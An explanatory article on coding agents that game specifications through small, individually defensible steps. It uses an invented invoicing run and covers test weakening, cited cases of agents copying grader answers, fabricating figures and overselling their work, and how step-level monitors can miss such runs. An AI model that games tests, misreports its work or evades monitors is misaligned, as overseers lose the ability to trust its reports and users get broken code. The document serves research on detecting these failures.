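# Individually acceptable agent actions that add up to specification gaming

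## How can acceptable steps add up to gaming a specification?

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out software tasks people describe in ordinary language. It edits the code and returns it with a short summary of what it did. People rely heavily on automated checks, especially tests, to judge the result. Specification gaming occurs when the work passes those checks but doesn't do what the person asked for. A single flagrant act can cause this, such as copying answers from the grader's files, but so can a series of small decisions over a long run, each of which a careful colleague might have approved.

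### How a coding agent works

The language model picks the next action, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out and returns the result. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. To fix a bug in a login module, the agent might read several files, run the existing tests to find out what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error and run the tests once more before it delivers the fix. This loop continues until the model finishes or hits a limit, such as the 15-minute cutoff for each task in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

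A step is one action by the agent, such as a command or a file edit, together with its result. A single task can take many steps. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran several models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 large programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 49 steps per task in a framework that offered only a command line, and 119 in a fuller one called OpenHands. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 153.

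A trajectory is the full record of a run, from the request through every step in order to the closing report. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the word in almost the same way, for the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions, and its automated monitor labels both whole trajectories and individual actions. A step-level rating is a judgment of a single step, like the one a developer makes when approving each command before the agent can run it. A trajectory-level rating, which some researchers call episode-level, is a single judgment of the whole run. A person or another language model can give either kind of rating.

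### Specification and proxy

The specification is what the person who set the task wants done, as far as the instructions and their evident purpose make that clear. A machine can rarely check this directly, so the agent works toward a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In software the usual proxy is a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Eighty tests check about eighty situations, but the specification also covers all the others.

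Specification gaming is scoring well on the proxy without meeting the specification. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for, but it turned his food to gold too. For a coding agent, the literal specification is roughly the wording of the task plus the tests.

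Many researchers use the term reward hacking instead. Strictly, reward hacking is specification gaming in which the proxy is a training reward, the score a model learns from. Thaman uses the term for exploits aimed at a reward or a measuring mechanism and treats specification gaming as the broader phenomenon. In practice, researchers now also use "reward hacking" for agents doing ordinary tasks outside training. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, uses it for "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

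### Sixty steps on an invoicing library

In this invented example, a user maintains a library that calculates invoices in US dollars and asks an agent to add support for other currencies. The request contains 12 requirements, including totals that are correct to the cent, current exchange rates, historic rates for old invoices, and correct refunds in foreign currencies. The user also supplies 80 tests. The agent takes 60 steps, most of which are routine reading, editing and testing, but six matter for the outcome.

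| Step | What the agent does | The reason it could give |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Widens the rounding tolerance in the tests from 0.005 to 0.05 | Currency conversion leaves small rounding differences, and the old limit dates from a dollars-only library |
| 22 | Skips a test that looks flaky, meaning that it passes and fails at random | The test failed once and then passed with no change to the code; it depends on an outside service |
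| 31 | Adds a branch for yen | Yen has no minor unit, so amounts must round to whole yen |
| 38 | Adds a branch for the exact amounts in a refund test | Partial refunds are an edge case, and this one came out wrong |
| 47 | Replaces the exchange-rate lookup with a fixed table "for now" | The rate service keeps timing out, and a table lets the rest of the work go on |
| 55 | Moves historic rates to "follow-up work" | They need new database storage, which belongs in a separate change |

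The 79 tests that still run all pass. In its final report, the agent says that the library now supports multiple currencies and that the tests pass. It lists historic rates as follow-up work.

The yen branch is legitimate because it states a fact about the currency and holds for every yen amount. The refund branch looks similar, since it also adds a condition to the code, but it holds only for the numbers in one test. It is probably the hardest of the six edits to defend. A reviewer with the test open would likely object, but one who saw only the edit, under a comment about partial refunds, might approve it. The example illustrates a mechanism, but there is little direct evidence so far on how often real reviewers approve edits like these.

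The original tolerance of 0.005 was half a cent, so an invoice total that was wrong by one cent failed its test. With the new tolerance, a total that is wrong by four cents passes. The agent widened the tolerance because a total fell outside it, so at least some of the totals the user received are wrong.

The exchange rates are now fixed at their values from the day of the run. If the table puts the euro at 1.10 dollars and the market rate rises to 1.15, an invoice for 10,000 euros comes out 500 dollars short. No remaining test catches this, because the test that the agent skipped at step 22 was the only one that called the live rate service. The skip looked harmless at the time because the lookup was still in place, but the agent removed the lookup at step 47, and the skipped test would have caught that.

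Refunds are correct only for the tested amounts. If the test refunds 40.00 euros, a customer who is owed 41.00 euros gets the wrong sum. Historic rates are missing, so an invoice from two years ago converts at the rate in the fixed table.

Even if every reason in the table is true, the user still has a library that is unfit to bill foreign customers. A reviewer could find most of the damage by comparing the finished work with the baseline, meaning the code, tests and requirements as they were before the agent began. The damage is much harder to find in any one edit, because part of it comes from how the edits combine.

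### A definition by effect

The agent in the invoicing run need not have meant to cheat. Whether a run is specification gaming depends only on how its outcome scores on the proxy and how well that outcome fits the specification.

There is some evidence that agents miss requirements in this unsuspecting way. Wang and Zhang use the term "specification satisficing" for cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one of their tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a method for cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into typed objects. The method was supposed to repair the fields that had failed to convert while preserving the good ones. The agent first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then switched to a design that could also overwrite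 good fields, noting in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes did little about such choices. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Wang and Zhang got a pass rate of 43.4% with no intervention and 44.2% when they told the agent to review its plan for errors before writing code. The rate was 49.6% when they asked the agent to act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task, report where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and then recheck each of those choices. These figures come from single runs over 113 tasks, so the gain over no intervention amounts to seven tasks, though the average gain over four runs was about the same size. Most likely, the agent did not count its choices as mistakes and so had none to report. These cases are not gaming, since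 the evaluation tests caught them, but the same choices would have passed a looser test suite.

Motive would also be a poor basis for a definition, because agents give good-sounding reasons for conduct that is plainly wrong. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier in five stages. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. Its reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", which is similar in tone to "for now" or "follow-up work".

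Defining the failure by its effect also includes ordinary bugs that no test catches, because code with such a bug scores well on the proxy without meeting the specification. The invoicing run differs from a plain bug in that the agent itself widened the gap between the proxy and the specification by loosening one test, switching off another, and fitting code to a third. A single refund error without such edits around it could be classed either as a plain bug or as specification gaming.

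UK AISI uses a narrower definition, which classes behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope set for it or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. This definition is easier to apply because a reviewer needs only the rules and the action. The invoicing run would probably not count as cheating under this definition, unless the user had forbidden changes to the tests.

### Blatant exploits and honest failures

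A long run can also hide one blatant exploit among hundreds of innocent commands. Thaman describes a case where OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB service log for certain record numbers. The honest route took about eight tool calls. In two calls, the agent instead listed the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them out. In such a run, the reviewer's problem is finding the right command, and AI models can't yet be relied on to help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found with its benchmark, HackBench, that current research agents cannot locate hacks well enough. Once found, the command is enough on its own to show the exploit, whereas a reviewer of the invoicing run could look directly at the skipped test and see nothing to object to.

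The agent would have failed honestly if it had left the code exactly as it was but said in its closing report that the exchange rates were frozen, that it had switched off a test and loosened the tolerance, and that refunds worked only for the tested amounts. The user would then have known that the library was unfinished even though the tests passed. In the example, the agent admits only to the historic rates, which may be worse than it sounds, because one candid admission makes the rest of the work look complete.

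Agents are often less candid than that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a real session in which an agent deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert, then reported the integration tests as converted. Severe overselling of this kind occurred in 1.8% of the study's public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Milder omissions seem to be far more common. For *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files and compared their reports with their transcripts. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four out of five of those incomplete runs, it did not tell the user.

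Current agents differ enormously in how often they cheat outright. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. These categories could in principle include gradual gaming, but Faisal's example is a single drastic act, in which an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A low rate is therefore probably weak evidence about runs like the invoicing one.

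## Why can a check on each step miss what the whole run does?

Whether a run is specification gaming depends only on its outcome, so a rater can approve every step of a run that games its specification. How easily this happens depends on what the rater can see at each step and what it is asked.

Let *a*ₜ be the agent's action at step *t*, and let *h*ₜ be the history before it: the request, the baseline, and every earlier action with its result. A step rater receives *a*ₜ and some part of *h*ₜ, and either approves or rejects the action. Whether a run games the specification depends on its complete trajectory τ. Let G(τ) = 1 if the run games the specification and 0 otherwise. The step-by-step check is adequate if it rejects at least one step in every run where G(τ) = 1 and no step in any other run.

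Checking each step can catch a bad run when one bad action is enough to make the run bad. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion. Under that definition, a rater who judges every step correctly also judges every run correctly. *HINTBench* (2026), a test for models that audit agents, similarly pairs its label for the whole run with a list of the risky steps.

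In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) define "safety drift" as a run in which every action is safe given its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety rule. For example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a working file, and then emails the team a summary that includes the raw data. They argue that step-by-step checks fundamentally cannot detect this. That is true of a rater who sees only the current action, but a rater who knows what the agent has already read can reject the email.

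### How much the rater has to remember

Computer security researchers worked out much of the theory decades ago. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Reading and sending are each harmless alone. To enforce the rule, the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file.

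Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. As *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the term, every run that breaks a safety property contains an identifiable point where the bad thing happens, and nothing that follows can repair it.

How much of the run a monitor remembers also matters. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by how much of the past they track and proved that those that track less can enforce strictly fewer rules. In his proof, a rule allows four events only in the order *abcd* or *badc*. A monitor that remembers which events have occurred, but not their order, will also allow *abdc*. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that a test failed and that the agent edited it, but not which came first, can't tell whether the edit was a response to the failure.

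Gaming by a coding agent fits this theory awkwardly, because the agent can undo most edits. It can loosen a test at step 14 and restore it at step 58, or finish its "follow-up work" before it stops. Alpern and Schneider use the term liveness for requirements that something good must eventually happen. Any partial run can still go on to meet such a requirement, and many requirements in a coding task are like this until the agent submits its work. Basin (2012) summarises Schneider's result as two conditions for step monitoring to suffice. The sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether the program complied, and nothing bad may happen partway through a run that complies. A run that loosens a test and later restores it fails the second condition.

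When an agent loosens a test, a step rater can reject that step at once, which also stops some runs that would have ended well, or it can wait. If it waits until the agent submits, and has the full history and the baseline, it can in principle reject the last step of every gaming run, but it is then rating the whole trajectory. So no theorem shows that step-level checks must fail. In practice, they fail because of what raters see and what they check for.

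An agent's actions are much easier to judge in hindsight. In *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on when to interrupt an unsafe agent, annotators receive a complete trajectory and instructions to identify the earliest action that signalled trouble, the action that crossed into unsafe behaviour, and the action that did the harm. A reviewer who approves commands during the run has to decide without seeing the later steps.

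Some rules can't be checked from a single run, even a complete one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes rules that depend on comparisons between runs, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs of a system. A comparable rule for a coding agent would be that it edits tests no more often when its own code fails them than when it passes them. Defining gaming by its effect mostly avoids this problem, because the outcome of a single run is then enough to show whether the agent gamed the specification.

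### Missing context

Suppose an agent changes the expected value in a test by one cent:

```diff
- assert invoice.total == Decimal("112.35")
+ assert invoice.total == Decimal("112.34")
```

This edit could come from either of two runs. In one, the old value was a typing error, and the agent worked out the right total before correcting it. In the other, the exact total is 112.349 dollars, which rounds to 112.35, but the agent's code drops the last digit, and the agent changed the test to match. A rater that sees only the edit has to give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong, however capable it is. A rater that also saw the earlier steps could tell the runs apart.

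Some real monitors get very little context. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), which covers agents that operate mobile phones, uses a step-level judge that receives only the current step, the previous step and the state that follows. Another of its judges rates the entire run from five evenly spaced points, including the start and end. On the 60-step invoicing run, these would be the starting state and steps 15, 30, 45 and 60, which would miss all six edits that mattered. A third judge reads windows of five consecutive steps, but those edits are at least seven steps apart, so no window would contain two of them.

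A rater can also have the full history and still lack the fact it needs. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that general-purpose step raters struggled with "silent errors" in data analysis, where the code runs normally but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent wrote code to draw a 5.5 km buffer zone on a map, and the program reported that it had saved the image. The rater marked the step correct, although the buffer was missing from the map. The history contained only the success message, so the rater would have had to open the image to catch the error.

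### A moving baseline

In this example, a performance test fails if a page takes more than 200 milliseconds to load. During a long run, the agent raises the limit eight times, by a tenth or slightly less each time. The eighth edit looks like this:

```diff
- MAX_MS = 388
+ MAX_MS = 426
```

A reviewer who tolerates changes of up to 10% approves all eight, and the limit ends up at more than double its original value. The reviewer has compared each edit with the state the previous edit left behind, so every approval has also moved the standard for the next one. The remedy is to change one term in the check:

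```python
new_limit <= 1.10 * previous_limit   # approves all eight edits
new_limit <= 1.10 * baseline_limit   # rejects the second edit
```

This works because the limit is a single number with a known starting value. It is harder to apply when the agent spreads its changes over many files.

### Losses below the rejection threshold

Suppose that 20 test files each contain a line that compares two invoices in full, and the agent replaces it with a line that only counts the entries:

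```diff
- assert invoice.lines == expected.lines
+ assert len(invoice.lines) == len(expected.lines)
```

The reviewer can measure how much an edit weakens the tests by planting faults in the code and counting how many the tests catch before and after the edit. The policy is to reject any edit that reduces this count by more than 5%. Each of these edits reduces it by 3%, so the reviewer approves them all. After 20 edits, a suite that originally caught 1,000 planted faults catches about 544 (1,000 × 0.97²⁰), or 54% of the original number.

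This calculation assumes that each edit removes 3% of what was left. If each edit instead removes a separate 3% of the original total, only 40% remains. If all the edits remove the same 3%, the suite keeps 97%. The reviewer can't tell which case applies just from how much each edit removes.

Lowering the threshold is impractical because it would block a good deal of legitimate maintenance. To guarantee that 95% of the power survives 20 edits, the reviewer would have to reject any edit that reduces it by more than about 0.26%. Tracking the total loss from the baseline works better. The first two edits together reduce power by 5.9%, so the reviewer would stop the agent at the second.

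### Steps that are harmless alone

A running total of individual losses fails when the damage comes from a combination. Here an agent makes two changes in different files:

```python
# step 12, rates.py: leave the amount blank if the rate service is down
except RateServiceError:
    line.amount = None

# step 33, totals.py: comment lines on an invoice have no amount
total = sum(line.amount or 0 for line in lines)
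```

With only the change from step 12, a failed rate lookup leaves a blank amount, and the program stops with an error when it totals the invoice. With only the change from step 33, blank amounts come only from comment lines, so counting them as zero is correct. With both changes, the customer pays nothing for any item whose rate lookup failed. Tests that check only that the program produces an invoice without crashing will pass.

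Each edit does no harm when measured separately, so no threshold would catch either one. A rater who sees the full history could object at step 33, but only by checking what the new line does in combination with the earlier one. A 60-step run has 1,770 pairs of steps to check, and some combinations involve more than two steps.

A monitor can avoid checking every pair by carrying forward a short summary of what has happened so far. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They tested it on 72 runs of simulated office and technical tasks, 38 of which contained a violation:

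| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step with no memory | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same judge with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running summary of the whole history | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The gap probably overstates the benefit of the monitor's summary, because the rules that update it are essentially the same ones that decided which runs counted as violations, and they don't check what an email contained. Only 2 of the 67 code-debugging runs in the full dataset violated anything, so the experiment offers little evidence about coding agents. It does suggest that a slightly longer window may not help much, since the three-action version caught only two more violating runs and raised more false alarms.

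### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor could give each step a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no rating, then combine the scores into a verdict on the run. Qiu and colleagues describe this arrangement for process reward models, which score individual steps in training, and note that the scores are typically summed or averaged. Another option is to take the highest score. The choice between the sum and the maximum matters a great deal, as a small model shows.

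In this example, an honest run has 40 steps, whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below x. Users will accept a false alarm on 5% of honest runs.

If the monitor flags a run on its highest score, all 40 scores must stay below the limit *c* in 95% of honest runs. That requires Φ(*c*)⁴⁰ = 0.95, so Φ(*c*) ≈ 0.9987 and *c* ≈ 3.02. If the monitor flags a run on the sum of its scores, the sum has a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.32, so the limit is 1.645 × 6.32 ≈ 10.4.

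Suppose that gaming is spread over every step and raises each score by 0.3 on average. The chance that a given score exceeds 3.02 rises from 0.13% to 0.33%, so the highest-score rule catches 1 − 0.9967⁴⁰, or about 12%, of these runs. The sum now averages 40 × 0.3 = 12, which is 0.25 standard deviations above its limit, so the sum rule catches about 60%.

Now suppose the gaming happens in a single step, so one score rises by 3 and the others don't change. That score stays below the limit with probability Φ(0.02) ≈ 0.51, and the other 39 all do so with probability 0.95. The highest-score rule therefore catches 1 − 0.51 × 0.95, or about 52%, of these runs. The sum averages 3, which is 1.17 standard deviations below its limit, so the sum rule catches about 12%.

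The contrast grows as the run gets longer. The table repeats the calculation for 119 steps, the average that Wang and Zhang measured for GPT-5.6-Luna in OpenHands.

| Rule | 40 steps, all raised by 0.3 | 40 steps, one raised by 3 | 119 steps, all raised by 0.3 | 119 steps, one raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 12% | 52% | 13% | 40% |
| Sum of scores | 60% | 12% | 95% | 9% |

A longer run makes widespread gaming easier to detect from the sum of the step scores, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps while the noise grows only with its square root. It also makes a single bad step harder to find, because more innocent steps could score high by chance. Since neither rule works well for both blatant and gradual exploits, a monitor could apply both, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. In the 40-step case, it would then catch at least 47% of the runs with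 widespread gaming and at least 42% of those with a single bad step.

Statisticians have studied the cases in between. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, considered a large number *n* of independent scores, a few of which have a raised mean. When fewer than about √*n* scores are affected, a classical method that adds up the evidence from all the scores fails. Using only the highest score works as well as any method when fewer than about the fourth root of *n* are affected, but falls short of the best method when more are. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same division in a broader class of problems, with a sum of squares close to optimal when the effects are numerous. For 60 steps, the square root is about eight and the fourth root is about three, so the invoicing run, with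 six edits that matter, would fall between them.

For that middle range, both papers recommend higher criticism, a method that John Tukey proposed in 1976. It counts how many scores exceed each of a range of cut-offs and compares those counts with the counts expected by chance. Tukey illustrated the idea with a psychologist who is proud of finding 11 significant results at the 5% level in 250 tests, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. It is uncertain whether the method would help with a single agent run, because the theory describes very large samples and Donoho and Jin's simulations used a million scores.

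### Scores that depend on each other

Assuming that the scores are independent makes their sum look more reliable than it is. A monitor might, for example, give slightly higher scores to every step of a run because the agent writes terse comments. If the correlation between any two scores is only 0.1, the variance of the sum rises from 40 to 40 + 40 × 39 × 0.1 = 196, and its standard deviation from 6.3 to 14. With the old limit of 10.4, the monitor would flag about 23% of honest runs. Raising the limit to 23 brings that share back to 5%, but the monitor then catches only about 22% of runs with widespread gaming, down from 60%. A correlation this weak hardly affects the highest-score rule.

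Better modelling can correct for some kinds of dependence between scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring for changes in the distribution of each score given the earlier ones, which would account for suspicious steps tending to follow one another. But if a harmless quirk raises every score in a run, no correction can fully distinguish it from gaming that does the same.

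### Looking for a change partway through

An agent may also work honestly for a while and start cutting corners only when it gets stuck. If scores average 0.3 higher from step 21 of 40 onward, a sum over the whole run catches only 24% of cases, because the first 20 steps add noise and no signal. A sum over the last 20 steps would catch 38%, but that requires knowing when the change began.

E. S. Page addressed this problem for factory inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), which introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In lecture slides on quality control, Bourazas contrasts it with the older Shewhart chart, which uses only the current observation and so works well for large, sudden shifts but wastes the evidence of small, persistent ones. CUSUM keeps a running total:

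S₀ = 0, and Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the score at step *t*, and *k* is an allowance that pulls the total back toward zero during normal operation. For a shift of 0.3, the natural choice is *k* = 0.15. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a limit. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently describes the total as the largest amount of evidence accumulated from any starting point. Searching over all starting points requires a higher limit, so in the example above CUSUM would catch fewer than 38% of the runs. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) for proof that the method is optimal in its own setting.

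*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to language-model agents. Its main detector learned from healthy runs to predict each step's measurable features, such as its text and tool use, and accumulated the prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a detector that had no memory on 1,002 runs with artificially introduced failures, including loops, repeated tool errors and drift away from the goal. The main detector's detection rate was higher by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, 14 points for four to eight steps, and 40 points for nine or more. These failures were not specification gaming, but the theory predicts the same pattern for any weak, persistent signal.

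Dubey's results also show how much a detector depends on knowing what normal scores look like. When a detector calibrated on one small open model monitored another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. In a run where the agent had fabricated a figure, the CUSUM total stayed flat because the fabrication didn't disturb any of the features the detector measured. The two invoice edits at steps 12 and 33 could be missed for the same reason. If both get ordinary scores, the sum, the maximum and CUSUM will all flag that run no more often than an honest one.

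## How does a test suite get weaker through reasonable edits?

A coding agent can make a failing test suite pass by fixing the program or by changing the suite. Test weakening is any change that leaves the suite catching fewer faults than it did at the baseline, even if the change was made for a good reason. Engineers often weaken tests for good reasons, and judging whether a reason holds usually requires information from outside the edit, such as the user's request or an earlier test run.

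The edits below are invented and apply to the same invoicing library as before. Most of them change an assertion, the line of a test that compares the program's result with the right answer.

### Removing a check

The bluntest edit deletes a test:

```diff
- def test_fax_delivery():
-     assert send_fax(invoice).status == "sent"
```

An engineer would justify deleting a fax test by saying that the library no longer sends faxes. That is a good reason if the user asked to remove fax support, but not if the agent removed it because it was hard to keep working. Human developers usually seem to delete tests for innocent reasons. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

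Skipping a test leaves it in the file but stops it from running:

```diff
+ @pytest.mark.skip(reason="tax service not available here")
  def test_vat_number_is_valid():
```

Here the reason is that the agent's environment can't reach an outside service. A reviewer can check this by seeing whether the test passed in the same environment before the agent began. If it did, the agent's changes are a more likely cause of the failure.

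An agent can also disable a single line. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano et al., 2026) gives the example of the command `sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py`, which comments out line 22 of a test file. The agent may be trying to find out which assertion fails, or it may be disabling one that it can't satisfy. Its later steps show which, because an agent that was only experimenting will restore the line.

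### Accepting more answers

```diff
- assert late_fee(days=30) == approx(12.50, abs=0.005)
+ assert late_fee(days=30) == approx(12.50, abs=0.02)
```

People usually defend a wider tolerance by pointing out that computers store decimal fractions inexactly. For an amount around 12.50 dollars, that error is far below a billionth of a cent. A fee that is off by a whole cent must have another cause, such as rounding at the wrong point in the calculation.

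Replacing an exact assertion with a looser one can remove even more:

```diff
- assert parse_date("03/04/2026") == date(2026, 4, 3)
+ assert parse_date("03/04/2026") is not None
```

An engineer might argue that a test shouldn't require one date format, because formats vary by country. Whether that is right depends on the specification. If the library serves British customers, the old assertion would catch a program that confuses 3 April with 4 March, while the new one accepts either date.

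Sometimes whether an edit is acceptable depends on who has the authority to make it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a case set at a fictional education company, where a test file required two different answers for the same input, 784 and 576, and so always failed. A senior engineer changed the check for 576 to accept either number, but described the commit as a fix to the worked answers that students see. The tests then passed, although only the company's curriculum board was allowed to change that file. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, ran the tests, read the files and reported a pass without opening the log that recorded the change. The model that took over from it noticed the loosened check but told the release owner that the tests were unchanged.

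### Rewriting the right answer

```diff
- assert shipping(weight=20) == 14.00
+ assert shipping(weight=20) == 16.50
```

The carrier may have raised its prices, which would make the old test out of date. As with the one-cent change to an invoice total, the edit doesn't show whether the agent took the new value from the carrier's price list or copied it from the program's own output. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which language models frequently wrote assertions that matched the program's existing output, so the tests passed even when that output was wrong.

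Snapshot tests make this mistake easy to commit in bulk. A snapshot is a stored copy of the program's output, such as a whole invoice page, and the test fails if the output changes at all. Testing tools offer a command that replaces every outdated snapshot at once. One of the replacements might look like this:

```diff
- <td class="sum">112.30</td>
+ <td class="total">112.3</td>
```

An agent that has just renamed a style from "sum" to "total" has a good reason to regenerate the snapshots. An unrelated change, such as a lost zero, may be one difference among hundreds in the new snapshots. To catch it, the reviewer has to check whether the rename accounts for every difference.

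### Keeping the real code out of the test

A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of a real component.

```diff
- invoice = make_invoice("EUR", 100)
+ with patch("billing.convert", return_value=Decimal("110.00")):
+     invoice = make_invoice("EUR", 100)
```

Suppose an agent replaces the currency converter in a test with a fixed answer, so that the test no longer depends on a live exchange rate. This is good practice in a test of an invoice's layout, but in a test of currency conversion it lets the test pass even if the converter is broken. To tell which case applies, a reviewer has to know what the test is for, which the edit doesn't show.

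Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for non-agent commits. The researchers identified mocks by the names in the code, so their results don't show whether a mock replaced something incidental to the test or the component being tested.

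The last edit in the catalogue swallows an exception, the signal a program raises when something goes wrong:

```diff
- post_refund(invoice)
+ try: post_refund(invoice)
+ except PaymentError: pass
```

An engineer might make a test ignore a failed refund request because the payment company's test server rejects requests at random and the test is about something else. This is reasonable if a later line checks that the refund went through wherever that matters. An agent can also suppress the error in the program itself, which weakens the suite without changing a test file. A function that used to crash now returns normally, so any test that relied on the crash to reveal the fault will pass.

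### Test edits in real projects

Nobody appears to have counted skipped tests or loosened assertions across a large sample of agents' commits. What researchers have counted is how often agents add, modify and delete tests, and the results don't suggest that agents routinely strip them out. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes that developers had accepted) in 391 Java projects, 18,375 of which showed signs of an agent's involvement. They compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for size:

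| Change to the tests | Odds with an agent, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Adding tests | 1.50 to 1.58 |
| Modifying existing tests | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Deleting tests | 0.51 to 0.77 |

Pull requests involving an agent that modified tests were also more likely to add assertions. These figures cover only merged work, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst edits. They also don't separate changes that made a test stricter from those that made it looser.

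When a program's intended behaviour changes, its test suite can weaken without being edited, because a test may keep passing without checking the new behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode did worst on these tests. The agents work in response to failures, so a test that still passes does not prompt them to act.

Much of the code that agents change has little test coverage to begin with. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) measured how many agent-added lines the projects' existing tests ran. The tests ran 61.5% of these lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none, so an agent would not need to weaken them to get its code past them. Error handling had the worst coverage even when the agents' own tests were included, and 81% of new Python error-handling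 lines were not run by any test, so a swallowed exception there would probably go unnoticed.

The agents' own tests raised coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones. In the Java pull requests that had untested lines but showed no gain in coverage, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. That looks like a test suite getting weaker through reasonable edits, but the counts come from at most 41 pull requests, and Dipongkor and colleagues don't report how many of the deletions were justified.

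Evidence conflicts on how much agent-written tests check. Banik and colleagues classified 86,156 sets of changes to test files by five agents and found weak assertions or none in 80.2%. Their weak categories include tests that check only that a result exists, that a mock received a call, or that a snapshot matches. The 80.2% figure overstates the problem, because a small change to a file may contain no assertion while the rest of the file has plenty. In newly created files, where this can't happen, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now well out of date. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found more assertions per line in agents' tests than in human ones, with similar gains in coverage.

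The closest thing to a direct count comes from training. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had an automated reviewer examine a model's practice runs on software tasks. The reviewer found "test-oracle tampering", meaning interference with the tests that define a correct result, in 3.69% of the runs. These runs solved the task 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. The most likely explanation is that the model turned to the tests when it was already struggling.

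### Severe cases in ordinary use

The best evidence on agents doing real work is the Transluce study of 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang used a language model to judge each session against a written rubric for two kinds of misconduct: overselling success, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. The judge marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

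| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

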